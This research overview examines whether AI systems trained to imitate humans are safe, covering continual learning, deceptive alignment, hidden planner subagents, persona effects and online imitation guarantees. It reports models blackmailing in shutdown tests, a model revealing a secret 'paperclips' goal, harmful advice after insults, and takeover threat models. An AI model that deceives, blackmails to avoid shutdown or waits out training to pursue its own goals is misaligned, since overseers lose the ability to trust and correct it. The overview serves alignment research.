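Some commenters blame the transformer, since its limited depth would be the same under any training method. One of them suggested feeding the top layer's activations back to the bottom, which would avoid the narrow channel of written tokens. Byrnes agrees that a network with a large enough internal state could in principle imitate another system's weights and how they change, but he doubts that training would ever find such a solution or that it could run without enormous extra computation. He also holds that reward cannot teach a model with fixed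 weights to learn continually, so his argument applies to frozen reward-trained models too. However, a developer can keep using reward to train a system in a subject that no human has mastered, which is not possible with imitation because it needs a human to copy.

### Models that never saw the subject

Nobody had done the linear-algebra experiment when Byrnes described it, so he relied on indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars that companies spend on training data and the trouble models have with unusual private code. He also cited the lack of new conceptual frameworks in the models' mathematics, but that evidence is weaker now that reward-trained models have produced major new results.

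*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that asking a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date does not reliably remove what it learned about later years. The developer has to leave that knowledge out of the training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) did this by training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They then tested whether models trained on such text could learn to program in Python, a language that did not yet exist. Each model saw a few example programs in its context and had 100 attempts at each problem.

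These models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, though they improved slowly as they got larger. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the context included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understood inverse functions, but such an edit is still very far from learning a field. The comparison with web-trained models is also imperfect, because errors in the scanned text make training on it much less efficient, and because some later facts got past the filter. The 13-billion-parameter model, for example, had learned about the United Nations.

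*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, August 2026) matches the thought experiment more closely. The researchers filtered a large collection of web pages down to 88 billion tokens suitable for American elementary schools and trained a five-billion-parameter model on them. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on unfiltered pages. When they asked about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, the model trained on filtered pages answered that it was "a cat with two faces".

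Li and colleagues then tried to teach the model the mathematics it had missed. They put three examples of each type of problem into its context, with solutions written by hand. This helped a little with elementary problems and not at all with harder ones. Explanations did not change the model's responses. Making the model larger helped with grades 6 and 7, where the problems still resemble elementary arithmetic, but hardly at all with grade 8. Given 1,024 attempts at each grade 8 problem, the model solved fewer than half as many as the unfiltered model.

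Byrnes would predict this, but the results do not show that his explanation is correct. Li and colleagues note that learning from context may be weaker in a model of this size than in the largest ones, and a few examples contain much less than a shelf of textbooks. They also trained the model further on elementary material and then with reinforcement learning. Its performance on harder mathematics improved only modestly, and it made no difference whether the reinforcement learning used elementary problems or problems from all grades. Because this training changed the model's weights, fixed weights cannot explain the modest improvement. A more likely explanation is that reward only reinforces solutions that a model already finds some of the time.

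The right kind of further training does seem to help. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that models learned new documents better when their training also included textbooks on the background knowledge the documents assume. The improvement was greatest on questions that required inference. This supports Byrnes's picture of knowledge as a tower in which each level rests on the one below. But models may not learn the levels in the same order as people. The model Li and colleagues trained was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single-digit numbers, although children learn to divide by single-digit numbers first.

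*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) offers some evidence against the strongest reading of Byrnes's view, that a model can use only concepts already in its weights. It describes a network trained only on artificial sequences, with no real text, so everything the network learns about natural language comes from its context. A network with fixed weights can therefore pick up some of the structure of a domain that was absent from its training, if that training prepared it to learn from sequences in general. The evidence is limited, because finding patterns in text is much easier than mastering linear algebra, and the training sequences did not come from human demonstrators.

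### Could imitation extend AlphaZero's improvement?

Byrnes developed much of the argument in an exchange with Cole Wyeth, who had proposed a safety scheme that repeatedly trains AIs to imitate people who have AI assistants. Byrnes objected that an imitation of a person cannot keep learning as the person can, so the first round would already be a "giant and unrecoverable step backwards in capabilities". Wyeth replied that since humans learn, a sufficiently good imitation of a human should too.

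By the same reasoning, Byrnes said, a good enough imitation of AlphaZero should learn as AlphaZero does. Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, running a network of about 30 million weights thousands of times. After the game it adjusts the weights, and it repeats this process for tens of millions of games. Byrnes thought it absurd to expect a general-purpose network to pick up that whole process by imitation. He thought the realistic way to reproduce AlphaZero's learning is to build AlphaZero, and that reproducing human learning would similarly mean working out how the brain learns.

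Byrnes proposed a test to make the disagreement concrete. AlphaZero would train at chess until it reached a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and stop. Next, a transformer would train on the full history of that improvement, from the first random moves onward. The transformer would then run with its weights fixed and without self-play, to see if it could keep improving to 3500. By the usual rating formula, a player at that level would score about 99.7% of the points against one rated 2500. Byrnes was sure that the transformer would fail, and Wyeth at first agreed that the claim it could succeed was "certainly false".

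Byrnes then asked why imitation should be able to extend the progress people have made since 1900 on a subject they still only partly understand, if it cannot extend AlphaZero's improvement. Wyeth answered that he had been thinking of current methods. He said a future imitator could pass the chess test if it had a chess simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero, though it would not have to use the same search. The writer gwern had already sketched how a language model might do something similar. It would write out a position with an estimate for each move, look ahead in text, correct the estimates and then train on the corrections. Byrnes did not object to this, because his point was only that something must change the weights, and training on the corrections does.

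Whether imitation can produce the process that changes the weights is still disputed. Wyeth imagines a system trained only to match human behaviour that nevertheless learns while it runs, either by updating its weights in a way it has learned from the demonstrator or through much richer activations than today's models have. Byrnes restated this as a search in which the developer writes down a large family of learning algorithms that includes the one in a person's head, and imitation finds the one that matches. He accepted that this could work in principle, but noted in his post that even ambitious automated searches for learning algorithms cover a space of only about 100 bits, which is tiny compared with the code of a real one. Wyeth agrees that such an imitator would have to start with a very good learning algorithm, which nobody has yet.

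The chess test would be expensive, but Byrnes suggested a cheaper version for research on *algorithm distillation*, in which a transformer learns to imitate a record of another AI learning. Researchers would end the record well before the teacher stopped improving, then check whether the student surpassed everything in it. Byrnes found no clear case of this in the few papers he had read. A student that quickly reaches the teacher's final score may have copied the teacher's final strategy without learning how to improve.

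### Adding a separate learning process

A developer could accept Byrnes's conclusion and add a learning process to a finished imitator. Byrnes argues that the result would be an agent trained partly by imitation and partly by whatever the added process rewards or reinforces, and that an argument for the safety of pure imitation would cover only the first part. His example is an AI that learns Pac-Man from people who are always kind to the ghosts. If the AI then keeps learning from the score, it will soon stop being kind to them. Without the added process, the imitator stays close to its demonstrators but cannot learn new subjects as they can. Wyeth answered that he wants no second objective, because his imitator would learn only in the ways a human learns. That would avoid the dilemma, but nobody knows how to build such a system.

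The learning processes that developers can add today have their own problems. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight of them on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. In one test, the model had to learn three tasks in order: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and answering questions about biology. One method, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only *self-distillation*, which trains on new examples while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour, ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

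The ranking was different when the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. Self-distillation now damaged what the model already knew, and the model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning did better on this task, adding new facts without losing old ones. But it did badly when the model had to predict share prices from companies' annual reports, where luck often decides whether an answer earns a reward. Methods that compress past context did little to help the model learn new tasks. The comparison used a single fairly small model, and the researchers warn against treating the ranking as definitive.

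These methods also differ in their objective, which matters for Byrnes's dilemma. The method that rewrites instructions keeps whichever version scores best, so it selects for results, as reinforcement learning does, even though the weights never change. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples can remain pure imitation. In a test with a simulated email program, the untrained model never completed a chain of three dependent tasks, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. After training on a stronger AI's successful attempts, it completed 40% of such chains, but only 6.7% of chains of ten. This is continual learning by imitation, but it needs a demonstrator that can already do the task.

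The same is true of the slower method developers already use, which is to periodically train a new model on more recent text. If people wrote that text, the new model is still an imitator, but its training now includes what they have learned since the last model. It can learn a new field only after people have developed it and written about it. The more of the new text that comes from reward-trained AIs, the less the next model is a copy of people.

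## Why imitating humans is thought to be safe

An imitator is trained only to act as people do, whether or not it can keep learning. Cohen and Hutter base their case for safety on this, pointing out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, and easy to tell from one. Training pushes a network away from poor imitations, so a highly advanced imitator should be very unlikely to behave this way.

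The argument does not depend on a theory of what happens inside the network. It does not cover agents that developers train with reward to plan far ahead, because those agents learn to be as competent as possible instead of imitating humans. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to limit the spread of such agents without placing the same restrictions on imitators. The case for safety from extinction requires only human-like behaviour, but AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* makes the broader claim that a system whose intelligence comes mainly from imitation should have human-like goals too.

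A good training score does not establish even that. The copy of the engineer that deleted the customer database once in a thousand decisions still matched the record almost perfectly. One accidental command can cause a disaster, but a takeover needs many steps that fit together. If it required twenty steps that no human would take, and the copy took each by accident with probability one in a thousand, the chance of all twenty in a row would be one in 10⁶⁰. For a takeover, something in the network would have to coordinate the errors. Most of the six objections that Cohen and Hutter answer therefore involve a *subagent*, a part of the network that makes plans and steers the output towards its own goals.

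### Planning without human limits

People plan, so a network that predicts their decisions well will probably contain something like planning. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worried that the network would learn only an approximation of this process, without the limits that keep human planning harmless. An engineer who wants a server to stay up plans a few weeks ahead, takes sensible precautions and then stops. A planner with the same goal, but no limit on how far ahead it planned or how sure of success it tried to be, would have reason to acquire spare servers, then power stations, and finally control over anyone who could switch the server off. The network may learn this kind of planning because it is simpler to describe without the limits, and learning algorithms tend to favour simple explanations.

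Cohen and Hutter reject the premise that human actions would ever look optimal in this sense. Someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is working very hard, but isn't taking over the world to guarantee the paper's success. They question how an AI could be smart enough to take over the world but unable to tell human planning from optimal planning. A network might treat people as human planners in most contexts and optimal planners in a few, but that explanation would be more complicated than treating them as human planners throughout.

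The reply works best for a *Bayesian* predictor, which gives each hypothesis a starting weight, higher for simpler ones, and multiplies it by the probability the hypothesis gave to each action the person took. Suppose "the engineer plans perfectly" starts with a million times the weight of "the engineer plans like a human", but gives each recorded action a probability of 0.1, while the second hypothesis gives it 0.5. The second gains a factor of five on the first with every action, so it is ahead after nine actions, and the record contains millions. Similar reasoning supports a formal bound for imitators that can keep asking the demonstrator what to do.

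When a commenter made a version of this argument, Krueger called it very good but was unsure how decisive it was. He was thinking of deep neural networks, which do not weigh every hypothesis from the start. He pictured a network learning through occasional sudden insights and memorising whatever its current insights do not explain. The network might learn to plan through one of those insights, and it would then plan unlike a human until it learned that people plan with shortcuts and restrictions.

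The danger during that period would depend on what the network can do at the time. When a network learns from a finished record, developers only score its predictions, and nobody carries them out. A rough planner inside it could do harm only if the developers released the network too early or if the planner somehow lasted until the end of training. Krueger himself allowed that imitation errors might be fairly harmless, and that developers might rule out planning by restricting the kinds of model they train.

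In the comments on Krueger's post, another reader proposed using a second network, a discriminator, trained to tell the imitator's actions from a human's. Even a simple discriminator should detect that the person would not take over the laboratory with weapons. For subtler plans it might need access to the imitator's internals, but spotting such a plan should be no harder than inventing it. Krueger replied that he did not expect anyone to achieve indistinguishable imitation on a deadline, and that he was concerned with the systems people would actually build in the coming decades. This disagreement is about the order in which real networks learn things and how far they get, so logic cannot settle it.

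### A planner that waits for training to end

The Bayesian calculation separates two hypotheses only if they predict different actions in the record, so a planner that acted exactly like a human throughout training would lose no weight. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019 and called it *deceptive alignment*. In the case of an imitator, the network would come to contain a subagent with its own goal. The subagent knows that it is part of a computer program, that wrong predictions during training will change the network's weights, and that its outputs will affect the world after training. It therefore lets the network imitate people faithfully until training ends, then uses the outputs to pursue its goal.

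Cohen and Hutter note that the examples in the 2019 paper concern reinforcement learning, although Hubinger believes the argument holds for any kind of training. That paper claims only that deceptive alignment could happen. Cohen and Hutter's case against deceptive alignment in imitators rests on two points.

The first is that the subagent has no reason to hold those beliefs. It exists only because it helps the network predict, and to do that it has to understand how its choices affect a computation that ends within moments. It never observes its choices changing anything outside that computation. The imitator must know a good deal about the world to predict people, but no part of it has to identify itself with a particular program on a particular machine, or care what happens after the next weight update.

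The second is that the subagent could not protect itself. To imitate people during training, the network must contain a part that works out what a human would do. The subagent's only important job is to approve that part's answer every time, and Cohen and Hutter write that "a rock could do that". Training should replace the subagent with something simpler, or reuse its part of the network to improve the predictions. The subagent cannot prevent this because it has only one safe choice, which gives it no control over the millions of small adjustments that follow.

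The subagent and the imitating part might also share weights. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that has learned to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If developers then train it only on pictures, the network gradually loses its ability to recognise artists. Similarly, the shared weights would become better at imitation and worse at deciding whether to imitate.

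They do not regard this second point as conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network, and nobody knows what designs future AI will use. The mechanism is also somewhat uncertain. Training changes a weight only to the extent that the weight affects the score. While the subagent approves everything, the weights that determine how it would act after training have no direct effect on the score. Training would erode them indirectly, through competition for space in the network or through the pressure towards simplicity that many training methods include. Experiments would be needed to find out how fast this happens.

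### Imitating a planner, or planning in order to imitate

In 2023, Yudkowsky remarked that a system able to simulate a human reasoning about means and ends must contain that ability itself. Cohen and Hutter accept this but reject the further claim that the ability will lead the system to discover the advantages of controlling humanity and act on them. A planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of what each action does. To predict how an engineer would order new servers, the system might give its routine the goal of getting servers and the option of sending emails. The routine would return a plan, but the system would only use it to predict the engineer's next keystroke and would not send any emails.

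For the routine to act on its own behalf, the network would have to give it a different problem, in which the available actions were changes to the memory of the computer it runs on. Doing so would not help the network predict people. If developers connect the network's output to a real keyboard, the emails are sent, but they follow the plan the engineer would have had. This reply rests more on logic than on how networks learn. It shows that the danger does not follow from the ability alone, though a network could still develop a dangerous planner in some other way.

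The argument that predicting people is harder than being one also affects whether an imitator can be trusted. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can play someone who makes mistakes without being as error-prone herself, and he would be surprised if networks trained to predict people ended up thinking as humans do. If he is right, nobody can trust an imitator on the grounds that it has a human mind. Trust would have to be based on how it behaves and on the expectation that it will keep behaving that way in new situations.

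Christiano partly agrees. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that a system trained on examples of a person trying to be nice would probably model the physical process that produced the examples, rather than acquire a general habit of niceness. He also grants that, in the limit, training on human thoughts produces a powerful planner that works out how to imitate them. He thinks the important question is whether a misaligned planner appears before or after the system's behaviour becomes superhuman.

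He distinguishes systems that plan because they imitate people, who plan, from systems that are already planners and imitate people because predicting them serves their purposes. He thought existing language models were much closer to the first kind, since it was easier to get them to solve a hard problem by having them imitate a person's reasoning. Each stronger model for which this remains true is weak evidence that the change from the first kind to the second comes late. In 2022 he estimated a roughly 50% chance that systems trained to imitate human thought would still be economically competitive when AI transforms the world. Today's leading models are trained heavily with reward, which counts against that estimate but is not evidence about when an imitator would become dangerous.

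Yudkowsky doubts that imitation can be exact enough. He expects training to produce a system that mostly does what its developers trained it to do, but with odd exceptions scattered among inputs that look normal. Image classifiers, for instance, badly misclassify some pictures that look ordinary to a person, called *adversarial examples*. He does not think any realistic amount of computing power would remove such exceptions. He also thinks that a learning process strong enough to reproduce human thought in detail could have aims of its own, unlike the simple procedure that adjusts the weights of today's networks. Christiano agrees that a lot of repair work may be necessary, but gives more than a one-in-three chance that methods for aligning AI will keep working, without a matching increase in effort, as systems grow.

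An odd exception does harm only if the system meets the input that triggers it, which may almost never happen in ordinary use. But an attacker can look for such inputs on purpose, and any procedure that searches a network's possible outputs for the highest-scoring ones can, in effect, do the same. Methods that use search to make a system better than its demonstrators are therefore more likely to trigger such exceptions in an inexact copy.

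### Directed attention, hostile hypotheses and stories about AI

Yudkowsky raised another objection in 2008. He argued that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, that whatever makes these choices has accurate prediction as its goal, and that controlling the world's computers would serve this goal. Cohen and Hutter answer that the chooser would have to believe that its choices could affect the outside world. Until then, its choices have affected only the computation they belong to, and a model of their effects that is limited to the computation is much simpler. Engineers also build computers so that the details of a calculation have no other physical effect that matters, which makes the chooser unlikely to discover one by accident.

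Christiano objected in 2016 that a predictor would consider many possible explanations of its data. One is that intelligent beings in another world are generating the data, in case a predictor somewhere is simulating them. These beings would reproduce human behaviour correctly for a long time, then insert a few well-timed "mistakes" to take over the predictor's world. Christiano considers this possible rather than likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that it is simpler to suppose that the data come directly from one of the worlds the beings would have chosen to copy, and that this explanation fits equally well. If the explanation with the beings were simpler, people should also believe it about their own lives.

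The last objection comes from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen. In it, an imitator of human text treats its text so far as the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It continues the story as such stories usually go, and the AI takes over the world. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless someone sets it up deliberately. Even then, the imitator would be copying a human author who does not know how to take over the world, so the text could describe a victory but would contain no plan that works in reality.

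This argument addresses the risk of a takeover, but not the risk of crimes that human authors do understand, such as blackmail, since any competent novelist can write a convincing blackmail letter.

### Models that copy characters

Models from several companies have resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where an AI faces being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. The models' later training might have accidentally encouraged such behaviour, or it might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned from human text. The paper concluded that gaps were largely responsible. The model treated a dramatic situation as the beginning of a story and continued with what an AI in such a story would be expected to do. In one test, the same model behaved considerably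 worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers then trained a base model on new AI-written stories in which AI characters behave well, none of them about blackmail or similar tests. After ordinary training on conversations, the model misbehaved much less than one trained without the stories. With a larger collection that also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These are a company's results on its own models in invented situations, but they suggest that the misconduct came from imitation alone, not from training on reward.

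*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the influence of text about AI more directly by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model was told that it was an AI assistant and had to choose between two actions in situations involving deception, power or shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before any further training.

| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Situations not covered |
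|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time, so 45% may partly reflect confusion. The harm from the documents about badly behaved AIs was small and did not carry over to other situations. After later training, it disappeared, and that model did slightly better than the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit from good examples was much larger and lasted. After the same later training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

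Stories about people have a similar influence. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to write 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone after being insulted. The trained model then did the same in ordinary conversations, giving harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. When trained without those 100 stories, it did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

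The model copied people who are helpful until someone insults them, which is enough to explain this result without a hidden planner. A developer who tested it only with polite users would have found nothing wrong. The model also picked up traits more readily from characters who resembled it. By default it took on the habits of helpful characters, but after an instruction to be unhelpful it took on more from dismissive ones. *Story Imprinting* also describes a model that learned from characters to avoid spreadsheet tasks. The characters never complained about these tasks and always gave good advice, but their body language suggested that they disliked the work.

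These findings fit the proposal by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. When they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". Paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and the model's later training is unlikely to have encouraged that goal. A system can therefore act like a deceptive planner by copying one from a text. Cohen and Hutter's objection that a subagent would have no reason to see itself as a program with a future does not apply here, because the character already sees itself that way. Their reply to Branwen still applies, because a character copied from human writing can be only as cunning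 as its author could make it.

Nobody knows whether the network has purposes beyond the character's. Marks and colleagues describe one view in which the network is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has purposes of its own. In another, it is more like a computer's operating system, which runs the character without wanting anything. This is the same question as in the dispute about hidden planners, and Marks and colleagues leave it open. Anthropic adds, in a shorter account of its *persona selection model*, that longer and more intensive later training might make future systems less like characters.

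There are already signs that the characters a model imitates do not fully explain its behavior. Models trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, often become harmful in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain this as a change of character, since someone who slips security flaws into code is probably malicious in other ways. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that such training also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct and consistent. A model damaged this way would no longer imitate any particular person well, good or bad.

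### Where human behaviour is no longer a guide

An AI trained to imitate text copies writers, and a writer who invents a murderous computer is usually harmless. The risk arises when developers give real tools to an AI playing that character. Training on a record of what people did at work, such as an engineer's keystrokes, avoids most of this problem. But the record shows how the engineer behaves on ordinary days, and it may not show what the engineer would do after learning that a theft couldn't be traced.

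Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore depends on the demonstrators being safe in the situations the copy will face, including some they never faced. No one has taken control of humanity, but this may partly reflect a lack of opportunity, and it is uncertain how people behave with unusual power. Few would choose human extinction even then, so the argument is stronger about extinction than about taking control.

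The argument also weakens as a system's outputs move outside the range of what people do, because it relies on comparing the system with a human, and some of those outputs have no human counterpart. If developers add training with reward, the system is no longer trained only to imitate people. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that keeping the resulting agent close to an imitator does not reliably restrain it.

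Even a pure imitator can end up imitating a superhuman AI instead of a person. If a developer asks it to continue a paper that solves a problem far beyond any living scientist, it has to write as the most likely author would, and that author may well be a superhuman AI. As developers request better work, the system has to rely less on what real people do and more on what they have imagined. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a warning from Hubinger that misbehaviour learned from text may become far worse once models see themselves as superhuman AI, because what people have written about superhuman AI is much more negative.

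## Online imitation and its safety guarantee

The argument that an imitator would not take over the world assumes that it keeps acting like its demonstrator after training. Real imitators learn from limited data and can drift away from the demonstrator's behavior, even if no part of the network has its own goals. *Online imitation* addresses this by letting the system keep querying the demonstrator while it acts. One version has a mathematical guarantee about rare events, including disasters.

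### How small errors grow

Suppose the engineer's copy makes one mistake in a thousand decisions when it is in the kind of situation the engineer gets into. A mistake puts it in a new situation, such as halfway through a change to the wrong file. The record does not show what to do there, so assume that every later decision is wrong too. On average, the copy then makes about 5 wrong decisions in a task of 100 decisions and about 368 in a task of 1,000. The longer task has ten times as many decisions but about 75 times as many errors.

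Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound. Let T be the number of steps and ε the probability that the copy errs in a situation the demonstrator meets, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε.

The square appears because the copy has T chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can worsen its performance for up to T steps. In some problems the total error does grow this fast, so no proof could improve the bound for every task.

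Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The developer first trains a copy on the demonstrator's record and lets the copy act. The demonstrator then says what to do in each situation the copy reached, including the bad ones. The developer adds these answers to the record, trains a new copy on everything so far, and repeats the process. The copy thus learns how to recover from the bad situations it tends to reach.

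When ε is measured in the situations the copy itself reaches, the extra cost is at most about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the engineer can repair any mistake within three steps, the extra cost is about 0.3 over 100 decisions and 3 over 1,000. But if a mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again. Interactive training therefore helps least with irreversible mistakes, which matter most for safety. It also lets half-trained copies act, so the developer needs a setting where their mistakes do no harm.

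Later work narrowed the gap between the two methods. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that much of the quadratic growth came from how earlier analyses scored errors. They studied training that penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave the demonstrator's action, as language models do. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and the copy can represent that behaviour exactly with one set of weights for all steps, the copy's shortfall grows only in proportion to T, even without interaction. In a simulated walking task, the shortfall did not depend on the length of the task. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, as people do, quadratic growth can still occur unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense above.

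### What the demonstrator knows and the copy cannot see

A copy can also do worse than the demonstrator because the demonstrator knew something that is missing from the record. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Someone tells the demonstrator where the prize is, and the demonstrator opens that box. The record includes the choice and the prize but not the tip. Since the prize was in each box half the time, the copy learns to open each box with probability 1/2. It therefore finds the frog half the time, although the demonstrator never does, and more data of the same kind would not help.

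The copy may also draw a false conclusion from its own choice. In the record, whenever the demonstrator opens box 1, the prize is in box 1. A copy that picks box 1 at random, and treats this choice as if the demonstrator had made it, becomes certain that it will find the prize. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. For example, if the engineer restarts a server only after a colleague phones to say the backup has finished, a copy that has never heard the calls might restart the server at a random moment, take its own restart as a sign that the backup is complete, and delete the original files.

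The solution is to treat the copy's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about what came before them. After the copy opens box 1, the probability that the prize is there stays at 1/2. If a frog appears, the copy concludes that the prize is in box 2. Without this correction, it couldn't conclude anything, because the record contains no frogs and both explanations have probability zero. The correction requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the demonstrator's choice. It also lets the copy discover the hidden fact by trial and error, which is acceptable in the box example but not when the trials involve backups.

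Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, studies experts who see variables that the log omits. Shao's method uses the history of events to recover some of the missing information, and it outperformed earlier methods in simulations of airline ticket pricing and robot control. It still depends on assumptions about how the hidden variables affect the expert's actions.

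### Asking when the candidates disagree

Methods like DAgger assume that the imitator can practise in an environment that restarts, like a driver who gets a new car after every crash. A company with only one customer database is not such an environment. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator for an environment that never restarts, even during training.

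The imitator is a Bayesian predictor. Its hypotheses, or candidates, are complete policies that the demonstrator might be following. Each action the demonstrator takes shifts weight towards the candidates that gave that action a high probability. The imitator's own actions do not change the weights, because they are not evidence about the demonstrator.

An obvious way to use the weights is to average the candidates' predictions. But a candidate with a weight of 1% that was certain the engineer would delete the database would then give the deletion a probability of at least 1%. Cohen and colleagues use a more cautious rule with three steps:

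1. Keep each candidate whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that candidate and all heavier ones, where α is a small number the developer chooses.
2. Take each action with the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates gives it.
3. Use the probability left over to ask the demonstrator, and do what the demonstrator chooses.

Suppose the engineer's imitator has four candidates, and α is 0.05.

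| Candidate | Weight | Run the tests | Skip the tests | Delete the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Lowest of A, B and C | | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 |

Candidate D drops out because its weight of 0.02 is less than 0.05 times the total. The imitator runs the tests with probability 0.70, skips them with probability 0.05, and never deletes the database on its own. It asks the engineer with the remaining probability of 0.25. An imitator that averaged all four candidates would have deleted the database with probability 0.02.

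If the engineer answers "run the tests" three times in a row in this situation, C's weight falls below the threshold. The lowest probabilities are then 0.80 and 0.10, and the chance of asking falls to 10%. The imitator asks often when it has seen little of the demonstrator's behavior, and less often as the candidates' predictions converge.

This rule also handles a planner that behaves like a human until training ends. Here training never ends, and the planner is one of the candidate models. It may predict the engineer perfectly for a year and build up a large weight. But when it proposes an action the engineer would never take, the true model gives that action a probability of zero, and so does the imitator. The planner can make the imitator ask a question but can't make it take the action, provided that the true model is still in the set.

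### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the starting weight of the true model of the demonstrator, and let |A| be the number of possible actions. The probability of asking at step t is θₜ. All the bounds use the quantity

s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Theorem 1 limits the questions:

expected value of (θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …) ≤ s.

The sum runs over all time, so an imitator that kept asking with a fixed 10% probability would violate the bound. The imitator may ask infinitely many questions, but they must become rarer. Without this theorem, the other results would be trivial, because a system that always asks imitates perfectly.

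Theorem 2 concerns the set of candidates the imitator keeps:

probability that the true model never drops out ≥ 1 − α/w.

If the true model starts with a weight of one in a million and α is one in a billion, the probability that the imitator ever drops the true model from consideration is at most one in a thousand. A smaller α lowers this bound, but it also makes the imitator consider more candidate models and request human demonstrations more often.

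Theorem 5 is the safety guarantee. Take any event that can happen within the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator acts the whole time. Let P be the probability that it happens with the imitator acting and the true model never dropping out. Then

P ≤ t²s / [log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3))]³, where x = t²s/(27p).

An event that is unlikely enough with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. As p approaches zero, so does P, though much more slowly. Adding α/w to P covers the cases in which the true model drops out.

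The proof depends on a limit on how likely the imitator is to take any action at each step. While the true model is in the set, the imitator takes an action on its own with at most the demonstrator's probability, because it uses the lowest probability that any model in the set gives that action. It also asks the demonstrator with probability θₜ, which can lead to the same action. Its total probability for any action is therefore at most (1 + θₜ) times the demonstrator's. In the example above, if A is the true model, the imitator runs the tests with total probability 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.925, which is below 1.25 × 0.90. The factor 1 + θₜ approaches one as the imitator asks less often.

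Behavioural cloning lacks this protection because the KL divergence it minimises barely penalises an imitator that occasionally takes actions the demonstrator never would. Theorem 4 bounds the divergence in the other direction, KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator), which does penalise such actions. If the true model stays in the set, the total divergence grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average per step goes to zero.

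Theorems 4 and 5 also require that the environment and the demonstrator be *fair*, which means that they respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. This rules out some cases of hidden information. If someone moves the prize before every round and tells only the demonstrator, opening box 1 never reveals a frog when the demonstrator chooses it, but often reveals one when the imitator chooses it. After enough rounds, the imitator would learn that the demonstrator picks each box half the time, stop asking, and start finding frogs. But if the prize always stays in the same box, asking solves the problem. The candidates "always opens box 1" and "always opens box 2" disagree completely, so the imitator asks once and learns which one is correct.

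### The travel agency

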